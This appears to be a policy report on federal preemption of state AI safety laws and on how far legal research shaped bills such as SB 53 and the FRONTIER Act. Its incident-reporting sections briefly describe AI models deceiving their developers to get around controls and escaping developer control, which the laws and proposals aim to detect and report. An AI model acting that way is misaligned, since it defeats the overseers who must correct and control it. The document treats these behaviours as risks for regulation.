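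Even an unlawful threat to withhold funding can work if a state cannot go without the money for the years it may take to get a court ruling. Bullock therefore thought the funding provisions were the part of the order most likely to affect state legislation, especially in Republican states with small budgets and large rural populations.

The administration applied pressure more directly in Utah. Roll Call's *State politics color reception to Trump’s AI ‘framework’ order* (2026) reports that in February 2026 the White House sent a one-page memo calling Doug Fiefia's frontier AI bill "unfixable", without giving any legal reason. Fiefia later withdrew the bill. Despite the order, Connecticut passed a bipartisan AI bill in May, and ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026) reported in June that states were increasingly regulating AI.

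### When can an agency override a state law?

When Congress deregulated the airlines in 1978, it barred states from regulating their prices, routes and services. Mondaq's *Inside The DOJ's New AI Litigation Task Force* (2026) contrasts that law with the administration's attempt to make AI regulation uniform across states without a new statute.

Congress can also authorise an agency to write rules, which then override any state laws that conflict with them. But an agency cannot preempt state law on a subject that Congress has not given it authority to regulate. For example, when the FCC repealed its net neutrality rules and reclassified broadband as a service it had little power to regulate, it also barred states from passing net neutrality rules of their own. In *Mozilla v. FCC* (2019), the D.C. Circuit struck down that general ban because the FCC lacked authority to regulate in that area.

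To preempt state AI laws, the FCC would have to find authority in the Communications Act, which allows some preemption of state laws on "telecommunications services" and "information services". Bullock argued in *Legal Issues Raised by the Proposed Executive Order on AI Preemption* (2025) that court precedents put AI systems outside both categories. The FCC had never claimed significant authority over AI development. Even Lawrence Spiwak, a strong supporter of preemption, researched the question and called an attempt at FCC preemption "a Quixotic exercise in futility".

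The end of Chevron deference further weakens the FCC's position. In *City of Arlington v. FCC* (2013), the Supreme Court applied that deference even to an agency's view of how far its own power extended, and left in place the FCC's deadlines for state and local governments to decide on applications for wireless towers. Since *Loper Bright*, a judge must decide independently whether Congress gave an agency the power it claims. Many conservatives welcomed that ruling as a restraint on federal regulators, but it also limits an administration's ability to use those regulators against the states.

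The major questions doctrine is a further obstacle. Replacing several large states' AI reporting laws is arguably a decision of great political significance, and a 1934 communications statute does not clearly authorise it. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, which generally opposes heavy regulation of new technology, said in May 2026 that the power to preempt ultimately lies with Congress, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Debate In Congress's Hands* (2026).

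### The FTC's deception theory

The FTC has clear authority over deceptive business practices, so it can say more about AI than the FCC can. It published a proposed policy statement on "the suppression of accuracy" in AI systems on July 1, 2026, almost four months late.

The FTC reasons that consumers expect an AI system to aim for the most accurate answer, so a company deceives them if it secretly steers the answers towards another goal. National Law Review's *Caught in the Middle* (2026) explains that, in the FTC's view, trying to obey a state law is not a defence. Suppose a developer of hiring software fears liability in Colorado and adjusts its scores so that fewer older applicants fail. If it does not tell the employers who buy the software, the FTC might accuse it of deceiving them.

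A state law that required deception would conflict with the FTC Act and be preempted. But the FTC also accepts that a company can avoid liability by prominently telling customers what its system is designed to do, as Mondaq's *FTC's Proposed Policy Statement On AI Accuracy* (2026) notes. The developer could therefore obey both laws by adjusting its scores and informing the employers. The laws would conflict only if the state also prohibited that disclosure.

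Bullock had similarly argued that Colorado's original law covered only discrimination that was already unlawful and did not appear to require untruthful answers. As far as he could tell, the FTC had never used its ban on deception to preempt a state civil rights or consumer protection law. *The FTC Statement on AI Bias Lacks Conviction* (Moriarty, 2026) concludes that the FTC did not meaningfully argue for preemption, even though the president had told it to. A policy statement cannot displace a state law by itself, though a company could cite it in court.

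*Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology* (Sequeira, 2026) reports that Colorado repealed the provision targeted by the FTC's proposal before the proposal was published. The revised Colorado law could still raise the same issue, because the FTC thinks it also gives companies a reason to adjust their systems' output. SB 53 and the RAISE Act barely raise it, since they require companies to publish and report information and do not dictate how their models should answer. Public comments closed on July 31, and some opponents objected that the FTC would itself be regulating speech. The statement still appears to be a proposal.

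### The Dormant Commerce Clause

Even if a state law doesn't conflict with any federal statute or rule, an opponent can still challenge it under the Constitution itself. Courts have inferred from Congress's power over interstate commerce a limit called the Dormant Commerce Clause, which bars states from discriminating against that commerce or unduly burdening it, even where Congress has not acted. Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that invests in AI companies, argued in September 2025 that some state AI laws violate this limit, and Trump's order directed the Justice Department to pursue the idea.

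The doctrine mainly prevents protectionism. California could not exempt its own companies from SB 53 while applying the law to a competitor in Texas. SB 53 makes no such distinction, and much of its burden falls on local companies because so many leading developers are based in California. In Axios' *Why Trump's AI executive order could crumble in court* (2025), Jed Stiglitz, who directs Cornell's Center for Law and AI, said the core of the argument "requires discrimination by one state against other states".

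Opponents of the state laws therefore prefer *Pike v. Bruce Church* (1970). In that case, the Supreme Court held that even a law that treats everyone equally is invalid if its burden on interstate commerce is "clearly excessive" compared with its local benefits. Arizona had ordered a company to pack its cantaloupes inside the state, mainly so that Arizona would get credit for their quality. The company would have had to build a new packing plant to comply.

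Andreessen Horowitz argued that laws like the RAISE Act are unlikely to make anyone much safer, and that their costs are therefore excessive. Bullock replied that this is a policy judgment, and that New York's legislature made the opposite one. In *Pike*, the Supreme Court noted that the case did not concern safety, a field in which courts had long accepted local regulation.

In *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023), the Supreme Court considered a California law that banned the sale of pork from pigs kept in very small pens. Californians buy a lot of pork but raise few pigs, so the cost fell mostly on farms in other states. None of the justices accepted the producers' argument that a state law is almost always invalid if its practical effect is to control business elsewhere. The Court also rejected their claim under *Pike*, by five votes to four.

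An AI developer's complaint would resemble the pork producers'. A company usually trains one model for the whole country, so a rule in one large state can affect what it does everywhere. After *Ross*, that effect is not enough to defeat the rule.

Bullock reads *Ross* as generally limiting the doctrine to laws that purposefully discriminate. That fairly describes the main opinion but understates the strength of the *Pike* test. Only three justices thought judges had no way to weigh the producers' costs against California's moral reasons for the law. Two more rejected the claim because the producers had not shown a substantial burden, and the four dissenters would have let the case continue. Most of the Court was therefore still willing to apply some version of the test, and a company with good evidence of very high costs might have a chance.

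The industry's complaint about a patchwork of state laws has better support in *Bibb v. Navajo Freight Lines* (1959). Illinois required curved mudguards on trucks while Arkansas required straight ones, so a truck had to change mudguards to drive lawfully through both states. The Court struck down the Illinois law. At the December 2026 panel covered by Keith, Matt Schruers gave a modern example that comes closer to this kind of conflict. Some laws require websites to verify users' ages while restricting the personal information needed to do so.

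SB 53 and the RAISE Act do not conflict in that way. A developer that reports an incident within New York's 72 hours will normally have met California's 15-day deadline too. Filing a second report is a small added cost for a company with $500 million in revenue. The argument would be much stronger if two states required incompatible safety measures in the same model.

Most published legal analysis is sceptical of the commerce argument for these reasons, but it comes from a fairly small number of lawyers and professors, some of whom favour AI safety laws.

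### The cases so far

xAI's lawsuit against Colorado raised the argument most directly. The company objected that the law covered any AI system that affected even one Colorado resident, wherever the developer was. It also argued that the law failed the *Pike* test. Two weeks after xAI sued, the Justice Department asked to join the case, and the court agreed. The department's own complaint relied on the Equal Protection Clause, according to National Law Review's *DOJ Intervenes in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado’s ‘Algorithmic Discrimination’ Law* (2026). It objected that Colorado was compelling and authorising discrimination based on characteristics such as race and sex.

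The department's choice suggests its lawyers saw equal protection as the more promising claim, though they may have left the commerce argument to xAI. Colorado then repealed and replaced the law, and the court does not appear to have ruled on the commerce claims.

In August the department supported xAI again, this time in a challenge to Minnesota's ban on AI tools that generate fake nude images of people. According to Raw Story's *Trump DOJ sides with Elon Musk in fight against nudify ban* (2026), the department filed a statement of interest, which lets the government give its opinion without becoming a party.

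Neither case concerns a frontier safety law. As of early December 2026, nobody appears to have challenged SB 53 or the RAISE Act under the Dormant Commerce Clause. Developers may see little to gain from suing because, according to Bullock, every frontier developer already publishes the kind of safety protocol SB 53 requires.

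## What would a federal preemption statute displace?

Congress could override state AI laws far more easily than the president or the courts could, because the Constitution's Supremacy Clause puts valid federal statutes above state law. How much state law a statute would displace depends on its wording, and the proposals since 2025 differ widely.

### How federal law displaces state law

In express preemption, Congress specifies which state laws a statute overrides, as it did for airline prices. Judges then have to decide which state laws that wording covers.

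Conflict preemption applies even without such a clause when a company cannot obey both the federal and state laws, or when the state law would obstruct what Congress was trying to achieve. In *Geier v. American Honda* (2000), an injured driver claimed that Honda had been negligent in selling her a car without an airbag. Federal regulators had deliberately let manufacturers choose among several restraints while airbags were being phased in. Honda could have obeyed both laws by fitting an airbag, but the Supreme Court blocked the lawsuit 5–4 because it would have taken away the manufacturers' choice.

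In field preemption, federal regulation of a subject is so thorough that courts infer Congress left no room for the states. The Supreme Court held in 1983 that only the federal government may regulate the radiation hazards of nuclear plants, though it let California refuse new plants on economic grounds. A statute with a few duties for the largest AI developers would probably not occupy a whole field.

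Congress must also choose between a floor, which states may exceed, and a ceiling, which they may not. The federal minimum wage is a floor, since a state can require employers to pay more. Federal meat inspection law is a ceiling for many slaughterhouse rules, because states may not add to them. The June 2026 House draft would have given developers 15 days to report most critical safety incidents, while New York's RAISE Act allows 72 hours. New York could keep its shorter deadline if the federal one were a floor, but a federal ceiling would let developers take 15 days in every state.

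### From a moratorium to the FRONTIER Act

The moratorium in the 2025 budget bill was much broader than any of the later House bills. It would have barred states for ten years from enforcing laws regulating "artificial intelligence models, artificial intelligence systems, or automated decision systems" (quoted in Hung, 2026). Laws that apply to everyone would have survived, but *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026) points out that Congress would have replaced the laws it blocked with essentially nothing. After the Senate removed the moratorium by 99 votes to 1, supporters tried to attach preemption to the annual defence bill, but that also failed, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026).

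On March 20, 2026, the White House published a legislative framework asking Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard", as Broadband Breakfast reports. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, called the framework "light on protection".

Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, released her own draft the same month. It would override state laws only where they conflict with it, according to Mondaq's *Congress Takes Aim At AI*. Courts do much the same even when a statute has no preemption clause, so many stricter state rules would probably survive. The Senate draft under negotiation that autumn would reportedly have gone further, but the talks stalled.

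In the House, Obernolte and Trahan's June draft would have displaced state laws on AI development for three years. Their FRONTIER Act, introduced in July, covers fewer subjects, but its preemption section has no expiry date. On November 19, Trahan proposed changing that section to set a federal minimum that states could exceed. She had not released the full text of her proposal by the end of the month.

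Supporters of preemption could also try to attach it to the 2027 defence bill. Lau and colleagues report, however, that the AI-related additions under discussion in November mainly concerned chip exports. By early December, the additions still did not appear to include a rider overriding state AI laws.

### What counts as regulating development?

The June draft covered any state law "specifically regulating the development of any artificial intelligence model". States could still have regulated how people and businesses use AI.

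How many state laws a preemption statute displaces depends partly on its verb. According to Bullock, a ban on state laws "relating to" AI would cover almost any law connected to AI. At the other extreme, the federal law on spam email displaces certain state laws that "expressly" regulate commercial email, so judges look mainly at what a state law regulates on its face. "Specifically regulating" falls somewhere between the two. No existing preemption statute contains the phrase, so there is no direct precedent.

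Bullock expects judges to look at a law's practical effect as well as its wording. He cites *National Meat Association v. Harris* (2012), which concerned California's ban on selling meat from pigs that could not walk. Federal law barred the state from adding to the rules for slaughterhouses, and California argued that it was regulating only sales. The Supreme Court unanimously disagreed, because the ban "functions as a command to slaughterhouses". By the same logic, a state could not require a training method by forbidding businesses to use models trained in any other way.

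The comparison is persuasive but not conclusive, because Bullock acknowledges that the meat statute's wording is broader. The House draft also exempted "post-deployment activities", which would protect some rules that indirectly affect training.

The line between development and use is hard to draw because developers do most of the important safety work before release. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *How the Great American AI Act Harms Workers, Children, and Civil Rights* (2026) gives the example of a biased or dangerous model, which the developer has to fix. A state that can regulate only the business using the model may be unable to get the underlying problem fixed. *Breaking Down the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act*, from the centre-right American Action Forum, also questions where the line would fall.

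The draft would have displaced some state laws without imposing an equivalent federal duty. California's SB 942 requires AI companies with more than a million monthly users to watermark generated images, audio and video. The *Trahan-Obernolte AI Framework FAQ* (2026), from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, lists SB 942 as partly preempted, with voluntary federal standards in its place. Bullock thought the draft would also almost certainly displace California's AB 2013 on training data, Colorado's replacement for its 2024 AI law, and parts of a Texas law that forbids developing AI systems intended to produce child sexual abuse material.

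### Four state laws under the two House bills

*The FRONTIER Act* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026) has a narrower clause, which bars states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in three areas: disclosures about catastrophic risk, outside audits of how developers manage that risk, and incident reporting. AB 2013 would probably survive because the training data summaries it requires do not concern catastrophic risk.

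Four imaginary state laws would fare differently under the two bills.

| State law | June draft | FRONTIER Act as introduced |
|---|---|---|
| Developers must test models before release | Displaced for three years | Unclear, but may survive |
| Developers must report safety incidents | Mostly displaced for three years | Probably displaced |
| Chatbots must protect children | Unclear | Survives |
| Victims can sue for ordinary negligence | Survives | Probably survives |

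**A duty to test.** An Ohio law requiring developers to test whether each new model could help someone make a biological weapon would have been unenforceable for three years under the June draft, because the draft's definition of development included evaluating a model before release.

Ohio could argue that the FRONTIER Act does not preempt its law because the law orders only internal tests. The bill's audit clause covers assessments by someone other than the developer, and its transparency clause covers disclosure. But if Ohio also demanded the results or required an outside tester, that part of its law would be preempted. The state might then have to rely on its ordinary investigative powers to find out whether a developer had run the tests. The developer could still argue that Ohio's law obstructed the federal scheme, as Honda did with the airbag claim.

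The sponsors of the June draft meant to replace the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois. The draft's wording supports that result for a duty to report a theft of model weights before release. The wording is less clear about a duty to report an accident involving a model already on sale, because a state could call that a post-deployment duty.

The FRONTIER Act names incident reporting directly and includes loss of control over a released model. The word "new" is ambiguous, though Congress could resolve this by deleting it. It could mean obligations created after the federal law, which would let California keep enforcing SB 53, or obligations beyond the federal ones, which would displace SB 53's reporting rules. The second reading is more likely, because the clause stops states from enforcing laws as well as adopting them, and the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section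 Summary* (2026) names SB 53 as a target.

The incident clause may also be too broad. The bill defines "catastrophic risk" by reference to frontier models, which limits the clauses on disclosure and audits. The incident clause begins more broadly, with "safety or security incidents involving an AI model", and the section's definition of a developer has no minimum size. The bill might therefore preempt a state rule requiring the maker of a small medical model to report dangerous errors, even though the federal reporting duty would not apply to that company. However, a judge might read the clause more narrowly because its heading refers to "frontier AI".

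**A chatbot rule for children.** Representative Erin Houchin, an Indiana Republican who backed the June draft, said it preserved states' ability to protect children, according to *Obernolte, Trahan release a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act* (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, 2026). Bullock was less sure, citing Idaho's Conversational AI Safety Act, which regulates companies that operate chatbots but might require changes to how a model is trained.

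A state ban on sexual conversations between chatbots and minors would look like a regulation of use if operators could comply by checking ages and filtering replies. But if they could comply only by retraining the model, a court might treat the ban as a regulation of development. The ban could therefore become easier or harder to defend as the technology changed.

The FRONTIER Act expressly protects state laws on harms to minors from using AI, including rules on sexual content, self-harm and parental controls. This was a major improvement for states, though the exception would not cover a rule protecting vulnerable adults.

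If a model helped someone poison a town's water, the victims could sue the developer for negligence, or failing to take reasonable care. The June draft would have preserved common law remedies, which include negligence claims, according to the *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Jay Obernolte's office.

The FRONTIER Act instead protects "generally applicable" laws that do not target AI developers. Negligence law fits that description, so the victims could probably sue. The developer might cite *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), in which the Supreme Court held that a ban on additional state "requirements" for certain medical devices also blocked negligence claims. But the FRONTIER Act's exception also covers generally applicable requirements, which weakens that argument.

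The victims would have much more trouble suing the auditor, because the bill, like the June draft, shields licensed auditors from such claims. The only exception is a federal lawsuit for death or serious injury caused by wilful misconduct, which victims would have to prove by clear and convincing evidence.

A state bill can combine several of these duties. Utah's HB 286, the Fiefia bill that the White House opposed, covered safety plans and incident reports, and also required child protection plans for some popular chatbots and let whistleblowers sue, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). Under the FRONTIER Act as introduced, Utah would lose the safety plan and incident report duties but could probably keep the other two provisions.

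### The case for one national rule

Technology companies, many Republicans and some policy analysts want Congress to set one standard. Houchin warned that a "patchwork of fifty different state laws" could leave America behind China. Andy Jung of TechFreedom, a think tank that favours light regulation, argued in May that preemption becomes harder as states pass more laws, according to Broadband Breakfast.

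The chief economist of the Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group, estimated in November 2025 that preemption would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. About $561 billion of this was extra tax revenue that he expected from faster adoption of AI. The estimate depends on the association's own assumptions about adoption and productivity, so it is weak evidence about the cost of complying with state law.

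The same analysis counted 131 state AI laws enacted in 2025. That is a lot for a national business to follow, but few of them regulate the training of frontier models. Schruers argues that inconsistent rules are hardest on small companies. That argument supports harmonising rules on ordinary AI products more than it supports removing SB 53, whose main duties fall only on large developers.

The interstate argument is stronger for frontier models. A model trained in California can harm people in Ohio, who have no vote in California. A strict California rule can also impose costs on customers everywhere. Even Fiefia would leave catastrophic risks of this kind to the federal government.

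Bullock also argues that federal agencies have far more experience than the states in writing and enforcing complicated technical rules, and that they handle national security. He thinks Illinois's audit law could lead companies to hire lenient auditors, because it gives the state no explicit power to write detailed rules. California also has little power to demand better safety frameworks, and according to Bullock, xAI complies with SB 53 by publishing a cursory one. A federal agency could set minimum standards for the whole country.

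### The case for leaving states some room

EPIC and many state legislators fear that Congress would remove protections without adequately replacing them. In June 2026, 203 state lawmakers from 42 states signed a letter opposing the House draft's three-year freeze, warning that the industry would "weaponize" the clause in court. Their concern about litigation is reasonable even if states would eventually win, because a legislature may weaken or abandon a bill to avoid years in court.

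A federal statute could also displace state requirements before its own take effect. The FRONTIER Act's preemption section has no delayed start, but its assessments of very large developers would probably begin at least a year and a half after enactment. Illinois could therefore lose its audit requirement before the federal one began. Congress could avoid this gap by displacing each state duty only when its federal replacement takes effect.

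Fiefia calls the states "laboratories of democracy", and frontier AI gives this view some support. Bullock found that parts of the June draft's transparency rules came almost word for word from SB 53. Congress would have had less experience to draw on without California's law. Fiefia also objected, according to Keith, that "three years is a lifetime in AI". The FRONTIER Act's narrower clause could last much longer unless Congress adds an expiry date.

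Bullock supported much of the June draft's federal framework but concluded that its broad preemption would make the bill harmful overall. He worried more about the laws states might pass from 2027 to 2029, when AI may be more dangerous and voters more concerned, than about those already in force. His preferred compromise is "one-to-one" preemption, in which Congress displaces a state duty only if it creates a robust federal version of the same duty. Except for its broad incident clause, the FRONTIER Act comes much closer to this than the June draft did.

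EPIC director Alan Butler wants Congress to match the strongest state protections and let courts resolve any direct conflicts. Trahan's proposed floor would also preserve stricter state laws, but the industry would still face different requirements in different states. Broadband Breakfast also asks who would decide whether a state law is "more protective".

That comparison could be difficult. New York requires faster incident reports than the June draft did. California defines an incident more narrowly than the FRONTIER Act does, because it counts stolen weights only if someone is killed or injured. If a state combined New York's deadline with California's definition, its law would be stricter in one respect and weaker in another. Congress could tell judges to compare the laws provision by provision, so that the state kept its faster deadline and developers still had to report every theft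 of weights to the federal government.

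## Which analyses did policymakers use?

Representatives Obernolte and Trahan narrowed the preemption clause in their June 2026 draft when they turned it into the FRONTIER Act. The new clause is close to what Charlie Bullock of LawAI recommends, and they may have taken his advice. But 203 state lawmakers and several advocacy groups had also objected to the broader clause, so the sponsors had other reasons to change it. The best way to tell whether Bullock's proposal influenced the bill is to look for evidence of how it reached the drafters.

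### Grades of evidence

| Evidence, strongest first | What it establishes | Clearest example |
|---|---|---|
| Text taken into a law or rule | Drafters worked from the source | The June 2026 House draft repeats parts of California's SB 53 |
| Citation in an official document | Officials knew the work and chose to credit it | California's governor credits a 2025 expert report for SB 53 |
| Testimony or commissioned advice | Officials heard the author's views | Gillian Hadfield advised California in 2026 |
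| Reported private consultation | Advice probably reached officials | LawAI briefed congressional staff on the 2025 moratorium |
| Resemblance alone | Officials could have found the idea there | LawAI's 2024 memo described the kind of letter Anthropic received in 2026 |

The ranking measures how well outsiders can prove that officials used a piece of work, not how much the work mattered. A phone call to a committee's lawyer might change a bill more than a report cited in a footnote, without leaving any evidence. An official might also cite a report to defend a decision he had already made, so even good evidence of use may not show whether the decision would have been the same without the research.

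Research groups have a reason to claim influence, because donors pay for it. LawAI's accounts of drafting bills, briefing congressional staff and advising European regulators are self-reported. They are decent evidence that LawAI did the work, since the officials involved could contradict an invented meeting, but much weaker evidence that anyone followed the advice.

### The expert report behind SB 53

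The best-documented case is the 2025 *California Report on Frontier AI Policy*. After Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in 2024, he set up a working group to propose something more practical. According to TIME's *California AI Policy Report Warns of ‘Irreversible Harms’*, the group studied the vetoed bill's weak points and took comments from more than 60 experts. One of its three leaders, the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li, had been a prominent opponent of SB 1047. The report lists among its reviewers Markus Anderljung of GovAI and Gillian Hadfield, who both co-wrote the 2023 white paper on frontier regulation.

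The group published its report on June 17, 2025. Three weeks later, State Senator Scott Wiener added transparency duties to SB 53. The state senate had already passed an earlier version of the bill by 37 votes to 0. Encode AI (2025), an advocacy group that co-sponsored the bill, said the amendments would codify the working group's recommendations.

Official documents support the claim that SB 53 drew on the experts' recommendations, although a sponsor has an interest in saying so. In the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), legislative staff described the amendments on outside assessments as carrying out the group's recommendations. Newsom later wrote in the State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026) that SB 53 "built on the recommendations" in the report. This second-grade evidence is unusually convincing because of its timing.

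Experts supplied many of the ideas for SB 53, but political bargaining seems to have decided which ones legislators kept. Jenner & Block's *California Continues to Lead on AI with New Legislation and Enforcement Steps* notes that legislators removed independent safety audits from the bill. They also let developers withhold risk assessments of internal models from the public and send the state confidential summaries instead, according to a later analysis by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. That analysis lists Anthropic among the bill's supporters, and several trade associations that opposed it or wanted further amendments.

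LawAI's contribution to SB 53 is harder to establish. In April 2025 it sent comments to the working group, in which Arnold and Bernardo defended training compute as a way to identify frontier models. SB 53 uses a compute threshold, but the figure of 10^26 operations is the same as in Biden's 2023 order, so California did not need LawAI to suggest it.

Bullock found that parts of the transparency rules in the June 2026 House draft bill came almost word for word from SB 53. Copied wording is the strongest kind of evidence that policymakers used a source, but here the source was a statute, and Congress has not enacted the draft. Some of the working group's recommendations thus reached federal drafters who may never have read its report. Wiener could now promote them in Congress himself, since he won Nancy Pelosi's House seat in November and has promised to introduce an AI safety bill.

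### LawAI's amendments to SB 53

On September 18, 2026, Newsom signed Executive Order N-9-26, which gave the state's Government Operations Agency until November 16 to recommend changes to California's AI safety laws. He asked for advice on four ideas:

- placing independent auditors inside the largest developers' laboratories
- having those auditors verify the safety documents that developers must already file
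- requiring a "kill switch" for frontier models
- widening the definition of a reportable incident to cover models that escape their developers' control.

While the agency was working, LawAI published *Recommended Amendments to California's AI Incident Reporting Provisions*, which focused on the last of these. SB 53 has four categories of critical safety incident. Three require physical harm, though very large financial damage also suffices for one of them. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, but only if this "demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk". LawAI argued that a developer cannot make that judgment with confidence.

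LawAI also thought the incident reports contained too little information. A developer need only give the date of the incident, the reason it is reportable, whether the model was in internal use, and a brief description. SB 53 does not let the Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES), which receives the reports, order a technical investigation or share a report with other developers whose models might fail in the same way.

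The agency's report, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, appeared on November 16. The table compares LawAI's main proposals with the state's recommendations as the governor's office and the press summarised them. The full recommendations may match LawAI's proposals more closely on details.

| LawAI's proposal | California's recommendation | How close |
|---|---|---|
| Report escapes, autonomous cyberattacks and stolen unreleased weights even if nobody is hurt | Expand incident reporting | Same direction, but Newsom's order had already asked for it |
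| Let Cal OES add new kinds of incident by regulation | Let the state set standards for safety, security and transparency | Loose |
| Cover every model a frontier developer builds, whatever its size | Set baseline standards for AI companies | Loose |
| Report near misses | None in the summaries | No visible match |
| Let Cal OES compel records and testimony and examine systems | Have Cal OES investigate after each emergency shutdown | Partial |
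| Send the state quarterly risk reports that also cover automated AI research | Disclose the computing power used to automate AI research | Partial |
| Share reports with other governments and warn exposed developers | Update safety guidance after each shutdown | Loose |

The state also went well beyond LawAI's list. CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* reports that the state recommended cutting the reporting deadline for critical incidents from 15 days to 48 hours. LawAI had proposed a 24-hour deadline, but for telling the state when a risk had risen substantially above the level last reported. The state would also license auditors, protect whistleblowers who are contractors or former employees, and allow limits on the use of AI to design AI.

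The closest match is poor evidence of influence because LawAI was answering a question the governor had already asked. Adoption of LawAI's more unusual proposals would identify it as a source. For example, it proposed that developers preserve evidence of an incident for five years and maintain reasonable procedures for detecting incidents, so that they could not avoid reporting by not looking. So far, the only evidence of influence is a similarity in general direction.

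Bills may soon provide a better test of the research's influence. The recommendations are not binding unless the legislature acts, and legislators can introduce bills from December 7. Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has said he will move quickly to put "full incident reporting and real shutdown authority into law". If a bill includes a five-year preservation rule, or lets Cal OES designate new kinds of incident in words like LawAI's, the evidence for that influence will be much stronger.

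### Gillian Hadfield and the licensed auditors

Hadfield, a long-standing author in this field, did have a formal role in California's recommendations. The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) names four outside advisers: Hadfield, the former White House officials Alondra Nelson and Jason Goldman, and the Stanford professor Rob Reich.

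California's plan is structured much like the regulatory market that Hadfield proposed with Jack Clark. According to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*, the state would set standards, and licensed private organizations would turn them into testing procedures, assess developers continuously and give regulators their unredacted findings. The formal advisory role and the specific match together make this the strongest case for an individual author's influence.

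Hadfield's appointment cannot explain why California chose private auditors, because Newsom had signed two laws on them, SB 813 and AB 1405, earlier in September, before he ordered the new recommendations. Her published work may have helped to inspire SB 813, but showing that would require separate evidence. She was one of four advisers, and the agency also consulted Cal OES.

The plan differs in one important way from Hadfield's regulatory market, in which each developer chooses its private regulator. California's agency recommended considering whether state officials should assign auditors instead. At a state senate hearing in October, Rif Saurous of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, had testified that auditors are "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships with the labs" because they want to be asked back. His testimony may have contributed to the recommendation, but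 the advisers could easily have recognized this conflict of interest without it, since it is familiar from accounting and credit ratings.

LawAI's best claim to having given commissioned advice comes from Europe, where its director, Christoph Winter, advised the European AI Office on the safety and security chapter of the EU's voluntary code of practice. That chapter requires signatories to report a serious cybersecurity breach if their model directly or indirectly led to it. OpenAI signed the code and reported the Hugging Face attack to the AI Office. If Winter helped write the reporting requirement, LawAI's advice had a practical result. But many independent experts worked on the code, and his general role does not show which clauses he helped write.

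### The memo on existing powers

The Institute for Law & AI (LawAI) published its memo on existing authorities in July 2024, nine months after Biden signed Executive Order 14110, so the memo cannot have influenced the order. LawAI treated the order's reporting requirement as already in force and analysed whether it was legal. The Commerce Department proposed its reporting rule in September 2024, two months after the memo, but the department was carrying out Biden's instruction.

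In the memo, LawAI explained that the Commerce Department could send a company an "is informed" letter under certain export rules, including one on support for the military intelligence operations of particular countries. Two years later, in June 2026, the department sent Anthropic such a letter, relying partly on a rule about foreign military intelligence.

However, the department had written those rules itself and had already used such letters to stop sales of chips and chip-making equipment, so its lawyers would have known about this option without a think tank's advice. The resemblance to the memo therefore does not show that the department relied on it. An internal legal opinion that cited the memo, or an official's account of having used it, would be stronger evidence.

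The memo deserves more credit as a forecast, because LawAI correctly thought new uses of export controls to oversee AI were likely in the near future. That doesn't show that the memo influenced officials. LawAI had also written that a president should rarely create a sweeping licensing programme without Congress, so a reader who followed its advice might well have decided against a letter that cut off every foreign user.

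LawAI discussed using the Defense Production Act to learn about dangerous models or slow their development, but Defense Secretary Hegseth threatened to use it to get Claude with fewer restrictions.

### Advice on preemption

LawAI's work on preemption reached congressional staff more directly, through briefings and memos that LawAI says it gave them on the 2025 moratorium. These may have helped some offices understand how the proposal would affect broadband funding. But 99 senators voted to remove the moratorium, and legal memos are unlikely to have produced that majority.

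The Trump administration seems to have been less receptive. When a draft of the order against state AI laws leaked in November 2025, Bullock published his objections, including that the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) lacked the authority to override those laws. In the order he signed in December, Trump still directed the FCC to consider doing so. The White House did remove passages attacking SB 53, but it may have done so for political reasons.

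Bullock favours having Congress displace a state duty only where a strong federal version replaces it. The FRONTIER Act, the July bill, came closer to this than the June draft did, but Trahan's November outline is nearer to what EPIC, the civil liberties group, wanted. Even if Bullock's argument influenced the July bill, it did not settle the question for Trahan, one of the bill's two main sponsors.

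### Advice on delegation and definitions

The influence of Bullock's drafting advice is hard to trace because the advice was good and conventional. In May 2024 he recommended that Congress expressly let an agency define terms such as "frontier model", and Congress had been writing such clauses for decades. A month later, the Supreme Court stated in *Loper Bright* that Congress may delegate this kind of discretion, so any later legislative drafter could have taken the idea from the Court.

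The FRONTIER Act follows the advice only in part. It fixes its main threshold at 10^26 operations but directs an official to write the requirements for licensed auditors. Neither choice is strong evidence of what its drafters had read.

Ball and Ramakrishnan proposed in 2025 that a law should cover companies according to how much they spend on AI research, and the FRONTIER Act uses AI spending, along with revenue, to define a "very large" developer. Few laws define the companies they cover by their spending on a technology, so this similarity is stronger evidence of influence than a shared compute threshold. Without a citation or a drafter's account, however, it doesn't establish that the drafters used the proposal.

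### Arguments offered to courts

Researchers can also address judges. Alan Rozenshtein, who holds a LawAI fellowship, filed a brief supporting Anthropic in the dispute over its designation as a supply chain risk. Even if a judge agrees with the brief, the judge's reasons may have come from the parties' own lawyers.

The request for a rehearing in the D.C. Circuit could provide another case. An article on LawAI's website traces the disputed words "otherwise manipulate" to H.R. 6430, a House bill from summer 2018. That bill defined a supply chain risk as something "a malicious actor" might do. Its manager, Representative Peter King, told the House that he had modelled it on the Pentagon's older power, which concerns adversaries. The final statute, passed in December 2018, kept most of the House's wording but changed the actor to "any person". By this account, the new verb, "manipulate", was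 never meant to cover a supplier that openly states what its product will not do.

If the full court rehears the case and relies on the same history, that alone would not show that LawAI influenced it, because Judge Henderson had already used the statute's legislative history in her dissent and the court could simply follow her. Better evidence would be the court citing LawAI's article or using a document that only the article had found.

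### The failure of licensing

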